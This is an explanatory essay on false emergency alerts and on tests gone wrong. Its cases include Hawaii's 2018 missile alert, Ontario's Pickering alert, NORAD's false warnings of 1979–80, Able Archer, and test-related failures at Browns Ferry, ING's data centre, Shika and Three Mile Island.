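That is weak evidence on its own, because the same words were in the alert that appeared on everyone's phone. The officer also had a reason to prefer this version, since he was about to lose his job and a warning given in good faith may be easier to defend than a careless click. He would also have had to miss the word "exercise" six times, though his colleagues all heard it clearly.

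Oliveira's interviews are better evidence for the officer's account. His colleagues had worried about his work for more than ten years, and they said he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. They were hardly trying to excuse him, and their complaint makes it more likely that he did so again.

By April the FCC had dropped its earlier caution, and its final report stated as fact that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*. The FCC's summary of its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018) lists the state's two reports and the audio of the drill recording among its sources, but mentions no interview with the officer. His account is probably true, but the FCC doesn't seem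 to have based its firmer wording on any new testimony from him.

Which safeguards would work depends on whether the officer chose the wrong menu item or believed the attack was real. Oliveira recommended a confirmation box that names the action, such as sending a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". This would probably catch a menu error, but an officer who believed in the attack would still click "yes". A separate computer for drills has the same weakness, because that officer would use the one for real alerts. Requiring a second person's approval could prevent both kinds of mistake, unless that person also believed the attack was real.

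### What the alert did to the public

In a later survey, 28% of respondents said they had believed the alert at first, 45% had been unsure and 27% had not believed it. Some residents doubted it because they heard no sirens.

So many people called the emergency number 911 that a large number of calls failed to connect, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). Someone with a real emergency that morning might not have got through, though the published findings don't identify anyone harmed this way.

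Calls from the public also flooded the agency. Hara reported that key officials couldn't reach each other because the mobile networks were overloaded. But the FCC found no evidence that this had stopped the agency from contacting local authorities or FEMA to correct the alert. It attributed the agency's phone problems to having too few people to answer calls. Staff had access to services that give emergency workers' calls priority, but none reported using them during the 38 minutes.

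Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) studied how people reacted on Twitter in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, a study from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They found 127,125 tweets from that morning containing words such as "ballistic", "shelter" and "alarm". Removing retweets and quoted tweets left 14,530. People posted 5,880 of these in the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 in the 38 minutes after it.

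The researchers read the tweets and sorted them by theme. Before the correction, people passed on the warning, tried to find out whether it was true and expressed fear. One person asked where the news about the missile was, and another said they had woken up, started crying and called their parents. After the correction, people blamed the authorities, complained about not knowing how to shelter from a missile and asked how they could trust the next alert.

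The complaint about shelter came even though the agency had held 41 public meetings on missile attacks, attended by 1,670 people in total, and had run well over 2,000 radio and television announcements. The study doesn't show how common any of these reactions were, because the researchers didn't report how many tweets belonged to each theme. They selected tweets by the words they contained, so some of the writers may have been outside Hawaii. Tweets from one morning also can't show whether people who distrust an alert system go on to ignore its warnings.

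According to the University of California, Irvine's UCI News (2019), the psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analysed 1.2 million tweets by the same 14,830 people, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. They inferred that these people were in Hawaii from their links to local accounts, such as those of radio stations. They measured anxiety by counting tweets containing words like "afraid" or "worried".

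*Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert* (Warren, 2019) reports that about 3% of tweets contained words associated with anxiety on a normal day, and about 8% did on the day of the alert. During the 38-minute alert, anxiety on this measure rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes. It kept rising after the agency tweeted that there was no missile, and took about two days to settle. Some people apparently didn't know whether to believe the corrections.

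Jones and Silver also divided people by how anxious their tweets had been before the alert. People who had used no anxiety words took 41 hours to settle, and even then used more of these words than before. Those with a moderate level took 23 hours. A small group with the highest level used fewer anxiety words after the alert than before it. Jones and Silver suggested that the scare had shown this group how much worse things could be.

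Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. Someone who happened to use no anxiety words for six weeks can only stay at zero or go up, and someone who used unusually many will tend to fall back towards their average, with or without a missile alert. The overall jump from 3% to 8% does not have this problem, but it still measures words rather than feelings, since a person can write "I was so scared" after calming down. Twitter users are also not typical of the population, as Jones and Silver acknowledged.

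### What Hawaii and the federal government changed

On the day of the alert, the agency suspended missile drills, required two people to approve every test and every real missile alert, and set up a command to cancel a mistaken alert within seconds. By 24 January it had added an all-clear message to the software's menu. It also dismissed the officer. Vern Miyagi, the administrator who had started the missile campaign, left his post.

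Other changes took longer. When Hara reported on 18 February, the agency had rewritten the missile checklist and added the missing step to notify the press officer. But he rated the software change to require two people's logins as only half complete, so for at least five weeks the two-person rule depended on officers remembering to follow it. The agency hadn't started on a separate computer for drills or a full written procedure for missile warnings.

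In its final report in April, the FCC advised alert agencies across the country to practise on a system that can't reach the public, such as FEMA's test laboratory. It also advised them to limit which employees can change a drill message, consider how often they hold no-notice drills, and plan in advance how to correct a false alert. It wanted Hawaii to remove "this is not a drill" from its drills. The phrase has special force there because it was part of a warning about the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

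Hawaii's members of Congress urged the military to take over missile warnings from the state. Representative Colleen Hanabusa argued that people had lost confidence in the state's system but would believe an alert from Pacific Command. The change would also have removed a step, since the state had to wait for a call from Pacific Command before it could warn anyone.

The FCC adopted new rules in July 2018, according to The Verge Today (2018). The rules gave emergency staff more freedom to follow the same steps in a test as in a real emergency, required equipment changes to block false alerts, and set up ways to report any that got through. The equipment changes might not have stopped Hawaii's alert, because an authorised user sent it through the proper channel. Hawaii's drill also went wrong partly because it was too realistic, so more realistic tests need better safeguards.

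In November the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees FEMA, recommended that FEMA require software suppliers to train the agencies that use their products. FEMA expected to do this by 31 October 2019, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *New missile alert report urges FEMA to make changes* (2018). Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii noted that the problems in the inspector general's report had not caused the false alert. KSL's *Hawaii's false missile alert leads to new recommendations* pointed out that Hawaii's software already let users preview and cancel messages.

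In 2018 the state legislature asked Hawaii's defence department to set up a task force to review the false alert further, with a final report due before the 2020 session. The head of the department gave the job to the administrator of the emergency agency, according to a letter the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2019) sent to legislators, so the agency was in charge of reviewing its own mistake.

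In November 2018 the agency still had its cancellation feature and continued to train its staff. It is unclear whether the two-person rule, the limits on drills and the FCC's 2018 rules all remain in force in 2026. None of them applied to agencies in other countries, and in 2020 the Canadian province of Ontario sent residents a false alert about a nuclear power station.

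## How else have exercises been mistaken for real emergencies, and the reverse?

On 12 January 2020, a routine check at a change of shift led to a false alert in Ontario about the Pickering nuclear power station. Each duty officer at the province's emergency operations centre had to log in to the live alert system to make sure it was accessible, log out, and then send a practice alert on a separate training system. According to the Government of Ontario's investigation, an officer logged in to the live system, believed they had switched to the training one, and sent a ready-made message. The alert went out at 7:23 a.m. to most of Ontario and parts of western Quebec, according to CNSC's *Emergency Management Ontario (EMO) False Alert* (2020), a presentation by Canada's nuclear regulator.

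The two systems used the same password, and an officer could have both open at once. They looked alike apart from the colours, the font and the words "live" and "training". Both offered the same ready-made messages, and the practice ones weren't labelled as exercises. All of them were about nuclear accidents, because the province's nuclear plan required those messages and the centre had prepared none for other emergencies. Officers could write something harmless when they practised, but according to the training logs, many regularly chose a nuclear message.

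The live system had one more confirmation prompt than the training system and asked for the officer's password again before sending, but neither step stopped the alert. The earlier prompts on the live system closely resembled those on the training system, except that they warned that the alert would be real.

Both officers on duty had about six weeks' experience, and the one who sent the alert was working a seventh day in a row. A flood emergency had cut their training short. Trainees had brought up Hawaii's false missile alert during that training, but nobody told them specifically how to prevent or respond to a similar mistake.

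The officer recognised the error immediately and had phoned a supervisor by 7:25. The correction still took 108 minutes, nearly three times as long as Hawaii's. A written procedure required staff to end a mistaken alert with a message in the same format, but nobody referred to it. Staff talked about "retracting" the alert, "cancelling" it, "pulling it down" or letting it "expire", without agreeing on what these words meant. Only one manager had a login for the system. Pelmorex, which runs it, repeatedly advised against a second alert. Some senior officials also heard about a brief power loss at Pickering earlier that night, and wondered for a while whether it was related to the alert.

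Ontario Power Generation, which runs the plant, tweeted at 8:06 that the alert was a mistake, but the province didn't send a correction until 9:11. By then reporters had begun to arrive at the plant. Ontario later labelled its test messages, gave the two systems separate logins and set up a new procedure for ending an alert, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### The wrong tape

A teletype operator in Colorado made much the same mistake on Saturday 20 February 1971. Wayland Eberhardt worked at the National Emergency Warning Center inside Cheyenne Mountain. The center ran weekly tests of the Emergency Broadcast System, the network that would have carried a president's instructions to the public in a war. To run a test, he fed a prepared tape into a transmitter, and printers in newsrooms across the country typed out the message. That Saturday he used the tape meant for a real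 emergency instead of the test tape. He had fifteen years' experience, and Gizmodo quotes him as saying "I can't imagine how the hell I did it".

Prairie Public (2020) recounts that Les Maupin, a broadcaster at a radio station in Minot, North Dakota, read a message that the president had ordered normal broadcasting to stop immediately. The message included a code word, "hatefulness", so that stations could check that it was authentic. The check could expose a hoaxer who didn't know the word, but it couldn't show that the warning center had sent a genuine message by mistake.

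Unlike Ontario's alert, this one had to be put on the air by staff at each station, and many didn't do it. The tape ran at 7:33 in Colorado, or 8:33 in Chicago, where the weekly test usually arrived at about 8:30. Flawn Williams, who worked at a Chicago television station, told the Goethe-Institut that the message took his and a colleague's breath away. But some stations ignored it because it came at the time of a scheduled test, and others couldn't find their instructions. By one estimate, only a fifth of the stations that received the order followed the full procedure.

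When the warning centre realised what had happened, its staff couldn't find the code word for a cancellation. They tried six times to cancel without it, and failed. More than 40 minutes after the first message, they sent a cancellation with the right word, "impish", according to Blakemore on the History Channel's website.

The same message led some stations to treat a test as a war and others to treat what looked exactly like an order from the president as a test. The second group happened to be right, but they would probably have done the same in a real attack.

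### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Engineers at its headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain were testing a new computer system with software that simulated such an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. The system then sent it automatically to other command centres, including those at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

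In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, and NORAD's staff could not tell at once that they weren't real. But officers at SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from satellites and radars, and within a minute they noticed that these sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. Senior officers held an emergency conference and ruled the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

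By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The plane from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, but the president was not on board.

Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, also describes a full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. His version is probably right. Although he wanted to reassure the president, his account was secret, he wrote it within two weeks of the event, and he admitted that the fighters and the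 command plane had launched. Bomber crews did start their engines during the false alerts of June 1980, and later writers may have confused the two events.

Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, as Eberhardt had in 1971. The National Security Archive calls that account a distortion. NORAD's investigators tried for four months to reproduce the error and failed. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD therefore had to guard against a fault it didn't understand, and it did so mainly by separating testing from the live system.

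The false alarm also worried the Soviet government, which learned of it from the American press, if not earlier. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly concerned by reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable".

### Link checks that reported missiles

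NORAD continuously sent a test message to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. Until 1980 this message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go.

Early on 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes what followed. At 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. They also had no display of what their own equipment was sending out, so they couldn't see the error.

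The SAC duty controller sent bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. When the screen cleared, he told them to shut the engines down but stay on board. Then the screen showed missiles launched from land, and the Pentagon's screen showed launches from submarines. *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper, lists sudden totals such as 200 and 2,000.

Staff at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a more senior conference, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. As a standard precaution when such a conference was called, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off. It took off even though NORAD's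 commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

NORAD then caused a second false alert while looking for the cause of the first. Its engineers set up the computers as they had been on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault, and they succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screens again showed many missiles, and its crews restarted their engines. NORAD had installed a program to recognise the error if it recurred, but the program didn't identify it immediately, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter. The error had also occurred for six seconds on 28 May, according to the memo, but staff had dismissed it as a glitch.

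The broken 46-cent chip was only part of the problem. With a different format for the line check, it would have produced a garbled test message rather than a warning of an attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, attributed the false warning to insufficient checks of outgoing messages. NORAD afterwards changed the format and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officers also now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before sending crews to their planes.

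Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, reportedly got a 3 a.m. phone call telling him that 2,200 Soviet missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, following a memoir by Robert Gates, a later defense secretary. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because the false alert that day started at 2:26 a.m. and the chip produced numbers made of twos and zeros, like 2,200. The match isn't perfect, because Gates wrote that the first report was of about 250 missiles.

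Accounts differ on how close these incidents came to war. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because people checked the data at every step and starting an engine is far from dropping a bomb. In 1985 GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, said the outcome depended partly on luck. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or during a crisis, the officers might have been more willing to believe their screens. That seems right, because in both years the staff relied most on the fact that the sensors showed nothing.

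### Did Soviet leaders mistake Able Archer for an attack?

In NATO's Able Archer exercise of November 1983, headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and Soviet intelligence listened in, as NATO expected. No test signal went astray, but historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for a real attack.

The Soviets had some reason to be nervous. The United States was about to place new nuclear missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Since 1981, in an operation called RYAN, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been telling its officers abroad to watch for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Soviet military planners also assumed that an enemy might use an exercise to hide its preparations.

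Much of the early evidence for a war scare came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He reported that during the exercise Moscow sent its stations an urgent message wrongly stating that American bases were on alert. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews American intelligence, examined the secret evidence. It found that the Soviet Union had put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert, and concluded that the United States might have unknowingly placed relations "on a hair trigger". The government kept the report secret until 2015. A memo by Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe at the time, described Soviet air units preparing for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots had noticed the unusual activity during the exercise and advised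 against raising the American alert level in response.

In May 1984, however, American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and that their alarming statements were largely meant to turn Western opinion against the new missiles. The historian Simon Miles supported this view in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which draws on the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. Miles argued that Soviet and Warsaw Pact intelligence knew Able Archer was an exercise. They had watched NATO hold similar ones in earlier years. He found no good evidence that leaders in Moscow expected an attack.

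The two sides are partly talking about different things. A commander can load weapons onto some aircraft as a precaution while thinking an attack is very unlikely, just as SAC's controller had crews start their engines in 1980. So the alert of the Soviet air units, if Perroots described it correctly, shows that somebody in the Soviet military took the possibility of an attack seriously, but not that the leadership expected one. Gordievsky's evidence has a similar weakness, because KGB officers had orders to report signs of an attack whether or not they thought one was coming. The present evidence seems to favor a limited and mostly cautious military response over a near-war. That response was still dangerous, because if Perroots had recommended an American alert to match it, Soviet officers would have had a real alert to report.

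### When staff take an emergency for a drill

At about 8:37 a.m. on 11 September 2001, an air traffic control centre in Boston phoned NORAD's north-eastern sector to report a hijacked plane heading for New York and ask for fighters. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller replied that it was not an exercise or a test.

The question was sensible because NORAD was in the middle of Vigilant Guardian, a large exercise based on an imagined Russian bomber attack, and the sector was expecting a simulated hijacking later that morning. Michael Bronner reports in *9/11 Live* (2006), a Vanity Fair article based on the sector's recordings, that the officer in charge of the operations floor first thought somebody had started the exercise early.

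The mix-up seems to have delayed the response very little. NORAD's commander testified that adjusting to the real situation took about 30 seconds, and the 9/11 Commission found that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response because more staff than usual were on duty. The first plane hit the World Trade Center about nine minutes after the call, so saving half a minute seems unlikely to have prevented the crash.

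The sector's staff could also easily settle their doubts, because the person who knew the answer was on the phone. An officer looking at an alarm on a screen has nobody to ask, and a caller is little help when an enemy wants its actions to look like a drill. In the autumn of 1973, Israeli intelligence mistook Egypt's build-up along the Suez Canal for an annual exercise, and Egypt attacked on 6 October.

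### How drills make real warnings harder to believe

An invented example shows how the two errors are connected. Suppose a warning centre holds 52 drills a year, and 1% of them reach the staff without any sign that they are drills, perhaps because somebody forgot the label. That makes 0.52 unmarked drills a year, or roughly one every two years. Suppose also that a real attack happens once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. When a warning arrives with no label on it, the odds that it is a drill are

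0.52 / 0.02 = 26 to 1.

Although the labelling works 99% of the time, only one in 27 unmarked warnings is real. Staff who learn this from experience will reasonably doubt a real warning when it comes.

Holding half as many drills would halve the odds that an unmarked warning is a drill, to 13 to 1. Better labelling can lower the odds further, to 2.6 to 1 if only one drill in a thousand lost its label. For an unmarked warning to be as likely to be real as not, the centre could let only one drill in 2,600 go out unmarked, or one every 50 years.

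Staff can also check the warning against a source the drill doesn't affect. Suppose a separate satellite feed would confirm a real attack 95% of the time and would falsely confirm one in only 1 of every 1,000 drills. If the feed agrees with an unmarked warning, the odds change from 26 to 1 against an attack to about 37 to 1 in favour. Staff at SAC and the Pentagon used this kind of check in 1979 and 1980. A drill that also simulated the satellite data for realism would remove the best way to tell it from an attack.

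A 1 in 27 chance of a nuclear attack is still very large. It would justify any precaution that takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as waking a senior officer or starting an engine. The danger is that people treat a small chance as zero and do nothing.

According to Senators Hart and Goldwater, NORAD officers held 147 conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections was an attack. After the November 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of complacency in handling them. Hart and Goldwater found that the controllers had been good at recognising false data in June 1980, but wondered whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of similar data.

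### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Most of the research on this comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands of them and record which ones were followed by a storm. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the proportion varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, used this variation. It compared the number of people killed or injured by each US tornado from 1986 to 2004 with the local share of false alarms, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes.

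Tornadoes did more harm where false alarms were more common. In areas where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. If false alarms caused this, they matter about as much as how early a warning arrives.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, though, and did not observe how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways their model missed, such as how well houses withstand wind. Surveys come closer to measuring behaviour, but their results conflict. Joseph Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves after a warning. But respondents had little idea how common false alarms were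 in their county, and those who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. This makes it hard to attribute the result to people learning to distrust warnings.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents took shelter, and people who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would act. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter had reached a similar conclusion about hurricanes in *Crying Wolf* (1998). They asked South Carolina residents about two storms in 1996 that had threatened the state and then hit North Carolina. The false alarm over the first storm had little effect on who evacuated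 for the second.

The surveys are also limited because people may remember or predict their behaviour as more careful than it is. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can reduce the response to later warnings, but that the effect is often small and people don't automatically stop responding after one.

Even this may not apply to a mistaken drill. A false tornado warning usually comes with a real storm, so people can see why the forecaster was worried. The people of Hawaii and Ontario had no such reason to excuse the mistake, so it might damage their trust more. On the other hand, they had received one false alert, while some Americans get several false tornado warnings a year. The studies also looked at the public, so their findings may not apply to control room staff, who go through drills and false alarms far more often than residents do and see how each one turns out.

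Fear of losing the public's trust can also do harm. During Ontario's false alert, emergency staff understood that Pelmorex was worried about "alert fatigue", and the company later argued that a second alert would have undermined confidence in the system. Pelmorex's advice helped leave people with a nuclear warning on their phones for 108 minutes, yet none of these studies tested whether a prompt correction undermines confidence.

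## How have tests of emergency equipment caused the failures they were meant to prevent?

Testing equipment can cause a real emergency, not just a false alert like those in Hawaii and Ontario. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check a wall for air leaks and started a fire that burned for more than seven hours.

### Testing beside equipment in use

On 22 March, Browns Ferry had two reactors at full power and a third under construction. Below the control room was the cable spreading room, where the reactors' control cables separated and passed through walls into the reactor buildings. The plant kept the air pressure slightly higher in the cable room so that any leak would carry air towards a reactor rather than away from it. Workers had opened the seal around some cables to add more, and were closing it. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A*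 (1975), a notice to other American plants, they held a candle to the temporary seal to check for air leaks before installing the permanent one.

At the Brown's Ferry nuclear power station, the flame of a candle used to check for air leaks bent sideways at a gap of about two inches by four. An inspector packed the gap with foam and held up the candle again, and the draught pulled the flame into the foam, which caught fire. *The Fire at the Brown's Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (Comey, 1976), an article for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, quotes the inspector's statement to investigators. He tried to knock the fire out with an electric torch and smother it with rags. The first extinguisher he used "blew right through the hole without putting out the fire".

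The workers didn't realise that the draught was carrying the fire through the wall. The fire damaged only a few feet of cable on their side. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Division of Operating Reactors* (1976) reports that it spread on the other side through an area of roughly 40 by 20 feet that was dense with cables, and puts the number damaged or assumed damaged at 1,611. Nuclear Engineering International counts 628 of the damaged cables as safety-related. As the insulation burned off, bare wires touched each other and the metal trays that held them. Lights on the control panel glowed, dimmed and went out. Emergency pumps started by themselves, and started again after the operator had switched them off.

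The plant had two sets of safety equipment so that if one failed, the other would still work, but the cables for both ran through the burning area. Lochbaum (2016) recounts in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's.

Operators shut down both reactors within about 40 minutes, but the fuel still needed cooling. At first Unit 1's only water came from a small pump that served the control rods. The operators rigged up a larger pump, but it worked only when the reactor was at low pressure, so they opened relief valves to let steam out. The water level fell from its normal 200 inches above the core to 48 inches. At about 6 p.m. they lost control of the last relief valves, and the pressure rose until the larger pump could no longer push water in. They didn't regain control of the valves until 9:50.

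The electricians had switched off the power to the cable room's carbon dioxide system, and when a shift engineer tried to start it by hand, he found a metal plate over the crank. The local fire chief recommended water all afternoon, but the plant superintendent thought it was too risky to use on electrical cables. The superintendent agreed at about 7 p.m., and the fire was out by 7:45.

Comey wrote that the fire had almost caused a meltdown. The NRC's evaluation says that adequate cooling was always available, and the fuel does seem to have stayed under water. But Unit 1 depended for hours on an improvised arrangement, and then on one small pump that Comey thought would probably not have been enough for long. By his account, staff could also have used Unit 2's pump but didn't know this at the time. So the NRC's statement may be true of the equipment but overstate what the operators could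 do with it.

People at the plant already knew that the test was dangerous. A similar fire had started two days earlier, and the shift engineers who discussed it agreed that workers should stop using candles, but nobody stopped them. The NRC's investigators found that staff had not always told the right managers about earlier foam fires, and that managers had not acted on the ones they did hear about. The superintendent had watched an engineer burn some of the sealing material in his office, but he told investigators he had never thought that workers were testing it with candles. Other managers knew about the candles but thought the foam was fireproof. The electricians apparently knew both that candles were used and that the foam could burn. Plant staff had considered and rejected other ways to find leaks, such as an airflow gauge or cigarette smoke.

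The fire did about $10 million of direct damage, and the plant took 18 months to recover. In its first notice after the fire, the NRC told other plants to review their use of flames in leak tests. Its later rules required plants to keep duplicate safety cables at least 20 feet apart or to protect them with fire barriers.

On Saturday 10 September 2016, ING Bank tested the fire suppression system at its main data centre in Bucharest by releasing the system's gas. The gas, Inergen, puts out a fire by reducing the oxygen in the room, and it is supposed to spare computers the damage that water would do. But it leaves its cylinders under pressure and makes a loud noise. Motherboard's *A Loud Sound Just Shut Down a Bank's Data Center* reports that the noise destroyed dozens of hard drives. A hard drive reads data with an arm that hovers extremely close to a spinning disk, so strong vibration can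 ruin it.

ING Bank customers couldn't use their cards, cash machines or online banking from 1 p.m. to 11 p.m. The Romanian press put the number affected at more than a million, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Noise from fire drill breaks ING Bank data center*. The bank's own communications failed too, so it had trouble telling customers what was wrong. iTnews' *Fire tests blow bank data centre offline* quotes a letter to customers in which the bank said it had brought in 70 extra staff to repair the damage.

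There is less evidence about the cause than in the nuclear cases, because ING doesn't appear to have published an investigation. BBC News' *Fire drill knocks ING bank's data centre offline* reports that the bank confirmed the gas discharge had damaged its servers, but its spokeswoman could not confirm that noise was the reason. Noise is a plausible cause. Silicon UK's *ING Bank Data Centre Taken Offline By Noisy Fire System* puts the sound at 130 decibels or more, and Siemens' *Solutions for critical data Sinorix Silent Nozzle* says conventional gas nozzles often exceed that level. However, Siemens was selling a quieter nozzle, so it had an interest in making the problem sound common.

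Accounts also conflict on whether the system behaved normally. Motherboard reported that the gas pressure was higher than expected, but the bank's spokeswoman told the publication that the drill "went as designed". If she was right, the gas would have done the same damage in a real fire. The bank ran the test near drives that its customers were relying on. Moving its services to the backup data centre first might have kept them running for customers, but it would not have protected the drives.

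### Taking a protection away

On 18 June 1999, staff at the Shika nuclear plant in Japan were preparing to test Unit 1's ability to shut down in an emergency. The reactor had already been shut down for seven weeks for an inspection. In a boiling water reactor like this one, the control rods enter the core from below, so a rod that loses its support slips out of the core.

During an inspection at a nuclear plant run by Hokuriku Electric, three of the reactor's 89 control rods slipped out when all of them should have been in, starting a chain reaction in part of the core that lasted 15 minutes. The company blamed an incorrect valve adjustment, according to the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. The reactor did not shut itself down automatically, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Nuclear reactor's criticality accident covered up* (2007).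 Staff had taken the lids off the reactor vessel and the containment around it for the inspection, so two of the barriers that normally hold in radioactive material were open.

The physical damage seems to have been slight. The company found that temperatures rose a little and nothing else followed, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Hokuriku later analysed two scenarios for the event, and in both, power jumped but stayed within safe levels and would not have damaged the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2*. The event's rating of 2 is on an international scale of nuclear events that runs up to 7, the level of Chernobyl. There is reason to treat Hokuriku's calculations with some caution, because the company had hidden the event for nearly eight years.

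The plant's manager decided not to report the chain reaction. It became public only in March 2007, after regulators told Japan's power companies to search their records for undisclosed incidents. Within days, other companies admitted that control rods had slipped during inspections at five more reactors, as Japan Press Weekly's *At 4 other N-plants, control rods fell off* (2007) reports. Reportedly, none of these slips started a chain reaction. The companies had not disclosed them because the rules didn't require them to report slips that caused no emergency shutdown.

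Japan's Atomic Energy Commission and industry ministry said that sharing this experience could have prevented the Shika accident, according to World Nuclear News' *Reactions to Shika 1 criticality*. Sharing it would have prevented the accident only if the staff at Shika had changed how they handled the valves. At Chernobyl, the designers received the 1983 warning about the control rods, but the operators never did.

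The unplanned chain reaction in an open reactor was strong evidence that a valve error could defeat the control rods. Concealing it made the test much less useful, because for eight years only the people who had caused the reaction could learn from it.

### Failing to put it back

In the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, hot water from the core heats a separate supply of water, called feedwater, in the steam generators. On 28 March 1979, the feedwater stopped flowing. Emergency pumps started within seconds, as designed, but a valve on each of their two pipes was already closed, so none of their water reached the steam generators.

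Staff had closed both valves for a recent test of the emergency feedwater system. Most likely, nobody reopened them, though investigators never proved this.

The second pipe gave little protection against a lapse that affected both valves. If each valve has a 1% chance of being left shut after a test, and the mistakes are independent, both will be left shut after one test in 10,000. If a worker who skips the step for one valve is likely to skip it for the other, the chance is closer to one in 100.

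Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that the pumps were running but missed both lights. A yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why he missed the other, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, Three Mile Island Alert's copy of the official account of the first day. The plant had no systematic check of its valves at shift changes, so later crews had little chance of finding the mistake before the accident.

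An operator found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. Until then, the steam generators had removed too little heat, so the water around the core was hotter and boiled more. The timing suggests that the forgotten test step did not cause the accident, the worst at an American nuclear power plant.

The main problem was a relief valve at the top of the reactor's cooling system. It opened normally to release pressure but stuck open when it should have closed, 13 seconds into the accident. A light on the control panel showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

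In the first 100 minutes the plant lost about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of what the system held. If the leak was steady, only about 2,600 gallons had leaked by the time the operator restored the feedwater. For more than two hours after that, the operators could have stopped the loss by closing a backup valve. They had also cut back the pumps forcing fresh water into the reactor. According to the official account, the accident would have stayed minor if the relief valve had closed, if the operators had noticed and closed the backup, or if they had left those pumps running.

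Any one of those would have been enough, even with the feedwater valves shut for eight minutes, but opening them on time would not have closed the relief valve. The shut valves probably did more harm by giving the operators another problem to solve in the first minutes than by heating the core.

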